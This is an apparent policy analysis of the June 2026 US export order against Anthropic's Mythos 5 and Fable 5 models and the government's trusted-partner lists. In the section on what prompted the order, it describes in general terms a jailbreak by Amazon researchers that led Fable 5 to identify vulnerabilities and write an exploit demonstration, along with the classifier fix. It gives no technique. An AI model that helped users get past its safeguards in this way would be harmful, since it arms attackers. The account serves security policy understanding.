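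Checking SK Telecom alone would have turned up little. Tom's Hardware reports that the carrier earned roughly $1.9 million in China in 2024 and had seven employees there. A more thorough reviewer would have found UNISK, a wireless joint venture that SK Telecom formed in 2004 with China Unicom, a state-owned Chinese carrier. SK Telecom's 2025 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission still listed a UNISK investment worth roughly $17 million. SK Telecom also bought $1 billion of China Unicom convertible bonds in 2006, which became a stake of about 6.6 per cent that it sold in 2009 for $1.3 billion. Few reviewers would turn down a national phone company over a small joint venture and shares it had sold 17 years earlier.

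SK Telecom's parent, SK Group, is a conglomerate whose affiliates have extensive interests in Chinese semiconductors, energy and other industries. Tom's Hardware says the national-security concern is about the parent, and The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* also points to the group's business in China. The worry is presumably that the Chinese government could use those interests to pressure the group, and through it SK Telecom.

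But that objection would seem to apply to SK hynix too, which belongs to the same group and makes semiconductors, one of the industries in which the group has those Chinese interests. Neither the Post nor Tom's Hardware mentions any request to cut SK hynix off. Officials may have had intelligence about SK Telecom in particular, or may have considered a phone network more sensitive than a chipmaker. They may also not have dealt with SK hynix before the export controls made the question moot. Without a stated reason, Anthropic could not have known how to apply the decision to the next applicant.

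A rule against any group with large interests in China would also exclude far too many companies. Apple, one of the launch partners, makes and sells many of its products there. More useful questions are who can give orders to the team using the model, whether anyone in China could reach its accounts, and what the parent could demand to see. Anthropic prohibits access to its products from within China, so SK Telecom's seven employees there should not have been able to use Mythos anyway. A written commitment from the parent might have reduced the remaining risk, but it would give little protection if the Chinese government pressed hard enough.

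The White House alleged more than business interests, telling Axios that the recipient had "direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party", whereas the officials cited by the Post spoke only of suspected ties to China. A tie to the party would not normally appear in company accounts, whether the carrier's or its whole group's. If the claim is true, it probably rests on intelligence that Anthropic did not have. Officials have not published any evidence for it.

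SK Telecom denied the allegation. The Asia Business Daily asked all three of South Korea's big carriers for its article *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*, because the Post had not said which one it meant. LG Uplus, which uses equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, said it had never applied for Mythos. KT said an internal review had found no such issue. SK Telecom said there was "no basis for considering our company to be linked with China". Read literally, that statement is too strong, given the revenue and the joint venture in the company's own filings. It is hard to assess as an answer to the more serious charge while the accusers are anonymous and their evidence is secret.

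Anthropic's announcement of its Seoul office, which opened on 17 June, lists Naver, Samsung SDS, LG CNS and several other Korean partners, but not SK Telecom (Anthropic, 2026). Tom's Hardware, however, reports that SK Telecom was among the local partners named when the office opened, which would suggest that relations had survived.

### Two accounts of the same weeks

The officials describe a breach of trust. "They expanded it too far and wide," one told the Post. Another told Axios that some in the administration had argued for giving Anthropic a chance and were now having second thoughts. "They screwed us," the official said, referring to the whole affair, including Anthropic's response to Amazon's warning, and not just the list. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) also reported that unease had surged within national security agencies as Anthropic gave Mythos to more companies.

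A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had always worked closely with the government on expanding access to Mythos, and that it had revoked the carrier's access without being threatened with export controls. A person close to Anthropic told the Post that the administration first threatened export controls on 12 June, after Amazon's findings.

Much of this is compatible, since officials can consider export controls for weeks without telling the company. An article reposted by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman, says that officials did consider controls over the carrier but held off once Anthropic had revoked its access. According to Tom's Hardware, Wired also found that nobody threatened export controls at that point. But the White House told Axios that it had threatened Anthropic a couple of weeks earlier, which does not fit. Perhaps an official said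 something that the White House remembers as a threat and Anthropic does not. Otherwise one account is wrong, and the White House's looks weaker because Wired's reporting supports Anthropic's.

*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a narrower claim by Anthropic's spokesperson, that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations about the Fable jailbreak and the export controls. Officials could still have raised it earlier, when they asked Anthropic to drop SK Telecom. Albergotti's article, published on 13 June, was the first to report the Chinese connection. It said it was unclear how the organisation had gained access, so readers could easily have imagined a break-in. Two days later, as Gizmodo pointed out, it emerged that Anthropic had given the organisation access.

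Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. By 15 June, security experts were calling on the administration to reverse the export controls, and officials would have wanted to show that the decision rested on more than one jailbreak. Anthropic's sources wanted the company to look cooperative while it negotiated to get its models back. Gizmodo also pointed out the Post's disclosure that its owner is Jeff Bezos, executive chairman of Amazon, the company whose warning led to the controls. A story about earlier lapses by Anthropic takes some of the attention off Amazon. Nothing suggests that this influenced the reporting, but the account of the 111 comes from one unnamed official, and a second source would help. The many articles that repeat it don't confirm it, because they all draw on the Post.

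### Whether Anthropic had to give notice

No known agreement required Anthropic to tell the government before it added an organisation. The Post reports that officials reviewed and approved the list, but mentions no conditions. Two later articles, both paraphrasing the Post, make the arrangement sound more formal. Gyu writes that Anthropic went beyond the scope the government had approved, and The Asia Business Daily writes that the company had not promptly notified the authorities.

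The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June does not show that Anthropic had to disclose its users either. It explicitly barred mandatory government licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The Post adds that it gave officials 60 days to develop a process for identifying models that needed extra scrutiny, so the process did not have to exist before August. One official complained that Anthropic had not complied with the order's testing regime, but that regime was voluntary, was not yet fully in effect, and covered testing models before release rather than disclosing users.

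Still, officials who had just reviewed 111 names could fairly expect to hear about the next 50, even without a contract. But Anthropic had spent weeks discussing the expansion with the government, and if officials knew it planned to add about 150 organisations, the company may have regarded the last 50 as part of a plan they had already accepted. A short email could have settled whether the approval covered a fixed list or a set of criteria.

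Anthropic also had a reason not to seek approval for every name. It expected other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At 111 names per review, approving 100,000 names would take about 900 reviews. This is an argument against requiring approval, but notifying the government takes much less work. A developer can send a name to a government office when it switches on the account, or a day before.

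### Which failure the evidence supports

The best-supported claim is that the roughly 50 organisations already had Mythos when Anthropic disclosed them to the government. The Post's official said so, and neither of the people speaking for Anthropic's side denied it. They said the company worked with the government on expansion, but some organisations could still have started before officials had heard of them. However, the claim rests on one person's word, and Anthropic may have mentioned some of the organisations in earlier conversations without anyone adding them to a list.

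Accounts differ on whether officials went several days with a number but no names. Anthropic's side says it had shared a partner's name with national security partners. That sounds like a reference to SK Telecom, and is little evidence about the other 49 or so. The name also may not have reached the White House quickly. The Post reports that administration officials had spent months fighting over how to handle Mythos. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency all had views on export controls, while the Commerce Department, which issues them, was largely uninvolved. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading the response to Mythos, according to Nolan. If the name got stuck between these offices, the government shares the blame, unless it had told Anthropic whom to notify.

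Different vetting standards are a plausible part of the explanation, but the evidence for them is limited to one company. In its announcement, Anthropic stressed how much damage a successful attack on a member's code could do, and required members to meet security standards. A national phone carrier is an obvious choice given the potential damage. The government was concerned about who might have influence over the carrier, which the announcement does not discuss. Anthropic may have looked into SK Group's Chinese business and judged the risk acceptable, or it may not have looked. The reports mention an objection to only one of the roughly 50 organisations. The two sides might have agreed on nearly all the others, but officials may not have finished checking them before the export controls made the question moot.

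Revoking SK Telecom's access worked. The accounts that describe it say that Anthropic cut the carrier off quickly, and the company did not need a court order or a licence condition to act. But nobody seems to have agreed on what else should happen. None of the reports mentions anyone examining what SK Telecom had done with the model, or asking what became of any vulnerabilities it had found. They also don't mention a suspension of the other additions while officials checked them, which would have been the obvious step during the days when officials had no names. A suspension would have inconvenienced up to 50 organisations that were probably harmless, but only until Anthropic sent a list.

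Officials went from waiting for names to considering export controls, which could affect every foreign user of the model. The Post reports that the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency wanted to go ahead, while others in the administration urged caution. The cautious officials would have had an alternative to propose if there had been agreed intermediate steps, such as a deadline for names, a suspension if Anthropic missed it and then a review of the usage records. By mid-June the controls were in place, and one of the administration's conditions for lifting them was that Anthropic account for everyone who had received Mythos. Anthropic had by then handed over the names of the roughly 50 organisations, but officials were evidently still unsure the list was complete.

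## The June 2026 export order and the government's list of trusted partners

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. By about 10 p.m., both models were offline for everyone. The White House had earlier asked Anthropic to end a single company's access, SK Telecom's, but Lutnick's letter applied to all foreign nationals, and nobody had a list of which users were foreign nationals.

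### The order of 12 June

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for something the general rules allow without one. His letter covered every foreign national in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment, but usually about particular customers in China.

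Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a rule requiring a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick named that risk in the letter, as the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported, but he did not explain how a foreign military would use the models. The rule also covers only a defined set of countries, whereas the order applied equally to Canadians and Russians. Each licence would need its own application, and Lutnick threatened criminal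 and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026).

The Commerce Department could act quickly because an "is informed" letter skips most of the usual steps. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy do review ordinary licence applications, so readmitting even one foreign user by licence could involve four departments, although Commerce could cut off all foreign users on its own.

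Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order reached foreign nationals inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats a release to them as an export to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Suppose a German engineer works at Anthropic's San Francisco office on a temporary visa. On the government's reading, letting her use Mythos 5 there was an export to Germany, but it would not be one if she became a permanent resident of the United States.

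### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking requests from abroad instead would have cut off travelling Americans and left the German engineer's access in place. Even a good nationality check would have let many foreign nationals through, because Fable 5 had, by Anthropic's account, gone out to hundreds of millions of people. If, for illustration, 100 million of them were foreign nationals and a check caught 99.9 per cent, it would still miss 100,000, and giving each of them access might count as an unlicensed export.

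Mythos 5 posed a much smaller problem. Anthropic had released it to only a few Glasswing partners and knew who they were. A US partner could have identified the citizens and permanent residents on its staff and vouched for them, though not in one evening. Nothing indicates that Anthropic tried this in the two weeks that followed. It may have been unwilling to risk criminal penalties by relying on its customers' assurances, and it was trying to get the whole order lifted anyway.

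The access list was little help because it recorded organisations, while the order applied to individual people. A developer can cut off some users without also cutting off others only if it has already recorded what distinguishes them, such as nationality, ownership or industry. But a company that stores millions of passport scans in case of an order that may never come creates a new target for thieves. The government can avoid this problem by basing an order on something the developer already records, roughly as Lutnick did two weeks later.

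### Whether using a model is an export

Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order. Export rules restrict the release of technology, but a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's source code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. For years Commerce had not treated remote use of software as an export. Mayer Brown cites three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and points out that Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the department power over remote access. The bill suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked this power, though legislatures also pass laws to settle doubts.

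Commerce's best reply is probably that someone who can distill a model, by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, may not need the weights. Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. People can, with effort, recover source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule exempts object code. The analogy helps Anthropic, but it isn't perfect. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities by distillation, so it can hardly call the risk theoretical.

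Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Members of Congress were more cautious, saying in a letter of 18 June that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether the order was lawful. The trusted-partner list was a set of exemptions from the order, so if using a model remotely isn't an export, nobody needed a licence and the exemptions had no legal effect.

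### What prompted the order

The immediate trigger was a warning from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak of Fable 5, a way around its safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. According to Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that he was worried about every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

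Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said such evaluations were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, the centre tested both Fable's original safeguards and the later ones, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The centre may have considered the model too dangerous despite these safeguards, but Kessler did not describe the evaluation's findings.

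Officials also had an older grievance, the undisclosed additions to the Mythos list. Nolan, citing the Washington Post, reports that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, which suggests that this grievance influenced it. At worst, a jailbreak of Fable 5 gives a stranger some of the capabilities that Mythos 5 users already have. That is a reason to withdraw Fable 5, but not to take Mythos 5 away from vetted organisations unless officials also distrusted the vetting. They may instead have covered both names for the same model because they were in a hurry.

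The conditions for lifting the order are better evidence of why it was imposed. 최, a reporter for the Korean news site Newspim, writes that an official told the Washington Post the controls would end once the administration was confident that Anthropic had accounted for every recipient of Mythos and had strengthened Fable's safeguards against jailbreaks. Only the second condition follows from Amazon's warning. The official also said there were no plans to act against Anthropic's other products or other AI companies. The timing, however, points to the jailbreak as the trigger, since officials had known about the additions for some time without imposing controls, then imposed them a day after Jassy's call.

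Officials reportedly also suspected that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, which would connect the two grievances. It was unclear how they had arrived at this suspicion, according to Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, and it could be a garbled version of the SK Telecom story.

### Sacks's account and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, the White House adviser, gave the administration's version in a post on X on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the administration "reluctantly" issued the order. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting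 a consumer product ahead of safety after it had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He denied that the order had any connection with the company's earlier fights with the government.

Anthropic had given its side the night before in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It suspected that no developer could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost every new release in the industry. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the issue.

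The two sides also disagree about Friday's timetable. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. An official said that talks had already been going on for hours. Either way, 90 minutes was far too short for a repair, which eventually involved training a new classifier, so an offer to fix or withdraw the model that afternoon was in practice a demand to withdraw it.

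The evidence favours Anthropic on how serious the jailbreak was. The company later reported that several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could repeat them. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. Anthropic chose to show her the report, so she is not a fully independent witness.

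Sacks has a better case about what Anthropic should have done on the day. The company seems to have been right about the jailbreak but to have misjudged how officials would take its answer. They had little time to check its technical claims, and one source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Pausing Fable 5 for a few days would have disrupted customers less than what followed.

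Neither side had an agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under the proposal, a jailbreak scores higher

- the further it takes a user beyond existing tools,
- the more kinds of attack it works for,
- the less effort it takes to turn into an attack, and
- the easier it is to obtain.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion. A common scale would have reduced the disagreement in June, but only if officials had trusted whoever did the scoring.

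### What defenders lost

In a letter on 14 June, more than 100 security and technology executives asked Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. According to SC Media, the letter was titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections" and the group was led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. Two days later Fortune (2026) counted more than 125 signatories, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the National Security Agency. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes their complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it.

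Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security firm Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers. That is only half true of Fable 5, since any attacker using it also lost access. His point is stronger for Mythos 5, whose users were all supposed to be vetted defenders.

The practical loss is hard to measure. Mythos 5 had been out for three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. Anthropic also said its other models were unaffected, which, read literally, includes the older Mythos Preview. If Glasswing members kept access to Preview, they lost only Mythos 5's improvements over it. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, nevertheless told Bloomberg Government that the halt shortened the time defenders had to prepare before attackers caught up.

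If members lost every version of Mythos, the harm was greater. Anthropic's partners had reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in the 45 days after the April launch. At that rate, a two-week halt would delay the discovery of roughly 3,000. This rate is too high because many partners had started before the launch, but the June expansion should have raised the actual rate. Repairs were already lagging behind discoveries, so many of those flaws would have waited for a patch anyway.

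Gloster also worried about the form of the order, which barred foreign nationals. Security teams employ many people who are not US citizens, so the bar could split those teams, slow down patching and push people towards less transparent workarounds. Anthropic switched off both models for everybody, which did not split its customers' teams but meant that Americans lost access too.

The order showed customers outside the United States how suddenly access could end. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it, according to Nolan. Losing a model that is three days old does a hospital little harm, but it gives the hospital good reason to hesitate before building anything on the next one.

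### The letter of 26 June

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse, according to Nolan. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick, while Amodei took a hands-off role, which helped reduce the friction.

On Friday 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations in an annex and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. It still needed one to supply other foreign nationals, and the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. Lutnick reserved the right to alter the list "at any time". The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including major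 companies and government agencies, according to Semafor. A Reuters brief carried by CNA cited a source who said many were Fortune 500 companies.

As worded, the June order did not bar Americans. A US company whose users were all citizens or permanent residents needed no licence, so in principle it did not need to be listed in the annex. For listed companies, the annex removed the need to sort staff by nationality, which Anthropic had been unable to do. In practice, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the approved organisations, so unlisted US companies had no more access than unlisted foreign ones.

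The quoted exemption also doesn't distinguish between nationalities. A Chinese citizen employed by a listed US company could apparently use Mythos 5, while a British official at NATO could not. This seems odd in an order meant to keep the model from Chinese military intelligence. It makes more sense if the government was relying on employers, which can watch their staff and are subject to US law, but then the choice of employers matters a great deal. Lutnick's stated reason was that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to have access (Reddie, 2026). That may explain why Anthropic could supply the model again, but not why it could supply only these organisations.

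### The two lists compared

| | Anthropic's Glasswing list, early June | The government's list, 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Anthropic, after talks with officials | Commerce Department; nobody has said who proposed the names |
| Published criteria | Critical or widely used software and systems; security requirements | None from the government; Anthropic says members "operate and defend critical infrastructure" |
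| Size | About 200 organisations | More than 100 |
| Foreign organisations | Yes, from more than 15 countries | None reported |
| Who can remove a member | Anthropic | The commerce secretary, as well as Anthropic |

A source told Reuters that many of the approved companies belonged to Glasswing, according to The Indian Express, so officials probably started from Anthropic's list. A little under half of Glasswing's 200 members were left without approval, or more if some approved organisations came from outside the group. Some approved organisations may have received Mythos 5 for the first time, since Anthropic had released it to only a few partners before the order.

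Foreign members fared worst because the list covered only US organisations. NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the South Korean companies that had joined in early June could get access legally only through individual licences, and none of them is known to have received one. Some American members were also left off the list. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still working to restore access for both domestic and international partners. Nobody has publicly explained why those American members were excluded.

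John Coleman, legislative counsel at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, told Reuters that nobody knew how the government had picked the companies or why it had excluded everyone else. He thought the arrangement gave the government too much power. OpenAI's Sam Altman also objected to the government picking customers, but his objection was narrower because he accepted extensive safety testing. Altman had a direct interest because he had just limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

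The government's main reason was the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would get hold of the models. An official also told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration first, so that the government could harden its own systems. These are decent reasons for the government to check who gets a model, particularly as it knows more than Anthropic about foreign intelligence services, but poor reasons for keeping the criteria secret. A foreign spy would learn very little from a published rule that, for example, required members to run critical infrastructure and pass an ownership check.

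Much of Coleman's objection also applies to Anthropic, which published little about its choices and offered no appeal. But an organisation that Anthropic turns down can try another developer. If the government vets the users of every model at that level, a rejected organisation may have no alternative. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Bloomberg Government that companies would end up competing for political favour instead of customers. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that major policy increasingly came in private letters to single companies rather than in rules for all.

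### Access after the controls

Lutnick withdrew the June order on 30 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply either model to anyone abroad or to foreign nationals in the United States, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In return, Anthropic agreed to detect and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. None of these terms mentions the recipients of Mythos. Officials had asked for an account of those recipients and presumably got it, but neither side has said so.

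Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July with the new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how well it handles other jailbreaks. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming, which inconveniences ordinary programmers even though, by Anthropic's account, the jailbreak exposed nothing special.

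Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly, even though the licence requirement had ended. On 30 June only the approved US organisations had it, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government on the rest of Glasswing. Anthropic could legally have readmitted NATO the next morning. But Commerce could reimpose the controls with another letter, and Kessler reminded companies in July that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the administration's voluntary process. As in April, officials influenced the list even though no rule gave them authority over it.

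Anthropic also announced identity checks for certain Claude users, to make it easier to comply with future export rules, according to Techzine. How much these would help depends on what Anthropic checks. A passport shows citizenship, but a foreign passport does not show whether its holder is a permanent resident of the United States, and a driving licence usually shows neither. For business customers, someone would still have to check each employee. With records of users' citizenship and residency, Anthropic could respond to another order like June's by cutting off only foreign nationals, including engineers whose American teammates would keep access.

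By late 2026 Anthropic managed access to newer Mythos models mainly through its own application process. Anthropic says security teams can apply for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 through the Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists can apply for advanced capabilities through a separate programme. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview, so the application is now more likely than the price to keep a small security firm out. The US government still helps review applications for the most permissive cyber tier, but this mainly affects new applicants, since existing Glasswing members did not have to reapply for current models.

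## The GPT-5.6 preview and government review before release

On Friday 26 June 2026, the day Lutnick readmitted the first Mythos 5 users, OpenAI released its three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, only to a small group of partners. Sol was the most capable and had made its strongest gains in cybersecurity. The US government had asked OpenAI to limit the initial release, and OpenAI had told officials who the partners were. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July. No export control applied to GPT-5.6, so officials depended on OpenAI's willingness to cooperate.

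### What OpenAI told the government

According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI had been working with government officials on the release of GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic withdrew its models in June. The National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both part of the White House, asked OpenAI to limit the release. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

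In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, published on launch day, OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Officials therefore had the first partners' names by the time of the announcement, unlike those of the roughly 50 extra Mythos users. But OpenAI may have shared little more than names. It did not mention telling officials who owned each partner, what the partner wanted the model for or how many of its staff would use it. It also made no public promise to report partners that joined later.

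Bloomberg reported that the list had 20 partners and that Amazon's Bedrock was one way to get access, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's announcement did not name the partners. The company planned to add more the following week, including some international ones, according to Wired's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The Mythos 5 list from the same day had no known foreign members.

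### Whether officials could refuse a name

Accounts differ on whether the government received the names, commented on them or approved them. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had shared them. In a briefing that day, its executives told reporters that the company had sent the government a list and received feedback, and that they couldn't share details of how the White House was approving customers. Altman had told staff on the Thursday, in a memo reported by The Information, that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview.

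A White House official later rejected this kind of language, telling Axios in July that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases. The official was responding to a report that the administration had cleared the public launch, so the denial may not have been about the preview, although "scope" would naturally include who gets a model.

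The official was probably right about the law, since nobody has pointed to a statute that let officials block a GPT-5.6 customer. But Altman was probably right about the practice. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that only customers the administration had approved could use Sol, and by waiting for that approval, OpenAI gave the administration a veto. OpenAI could have stopped waiting at any time, but two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had taken Anthropic's best models offline with a single letter.

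No report describes officials turning down a name and OpenAI then dropping it, which would be the clearest proof of a veto. Which office replied, what it checked, how long it took, and whether OpenAI could treat silence as consent are also unknown. The officials' approval was close to a formality if they sent back all 20 names without comment, but it worked much like a licence if they struck out five.

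*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes one critic, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who said the United States had had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules since Mythos. Ball was describing the government's general approach, so his comment doesn't establish what happened to these 20 names.

### The executive order of 2 June

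OpenAI presented the preview as a stopgap until agencies carried out an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers.

The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others. Only cyber capability matters, so a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

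Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA lead the work, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role. The text places the 30 days before release to "other trusted partners", though press reports usually describe them as coming before public release. The government would therefore get access first, followed by selected partners and then possibly everyone else. The order does not require the developer to hand over a customer list.

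Under the order, developers can "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security must also help agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get covered models where appropriate. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners, no deadline for officials to answer and no procedure for appeals or removals. The word "collaborate" also leaves unclear who decides if a developer and the government disagree. On the day of the signing, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Fortune (2026) that he was worried about how vague the selection of partners was.

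An accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), claims that the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". That is hard to reconcile with helping to choose the first customers for a commercial product, since a bank with early access can fix its software before its competitors do.

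The order places no duties on developers, and it states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. This gives companies only limited protection, because agencies keep whatever powers they have under other laws. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, points out that the clause does not address export controls. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

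Officials expected much more than the text of the order called for. Lutnick spoke to Altman on Wednesday 24 June and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, according to Axios. He warned OpenAI not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies, even though it had already shared its plans with senior officials, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. But according to OpenAI, the framework did not exist yet, and there is no report that the National Security Agency had designated GPT-5.6 a covered model. OpenAI was meeting a request from officials that the order did not oblige it to meet.

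### Informing, consulting and seeking approval

A developer can involve the government in its access list by informing officials of each name, consulting them and then deciding for itself, or waiting for their approval.

| | What the government gets | Delay | Who answers for a bad admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | The names, and a chance to object | Almost none | The developer |
| Consulting | A chance to warn the developer before access begins | Up to an agreed deadline | The developer, most clearly if it ignored a warning |
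| Seeking approval | A veto | As long as officials take | The government and the developer, if both admit their part |

The longer the list, the more delay approval adds compared with consultation. Suppose an office can check five organisations per working day. It would approve OpenAI's 20 partners in four days, but the roughly 200 in Project Glasswing would take 40 working days, or eight weeks. If the developer instead consulted officials and treated silence after three days as consent, all 200 could start within three days. The office would have checked only 15 of them by then, so it would need to check the organisations that concerned it most first.

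SK Telecom's brief membership of Glasswing suggests that consultation would often be enough. Anthropic cut the carrier off as soon as the White House asked, so if officials had seen its name a few days earlier, they could probably have kept it out with a phone call. Requiring approval would also have kept it out, but might have delayed the other organisations in its batch. Approval is more useful when a developer has ignored warnings before, or when a new user could do serious damage before anyone revoked its access.

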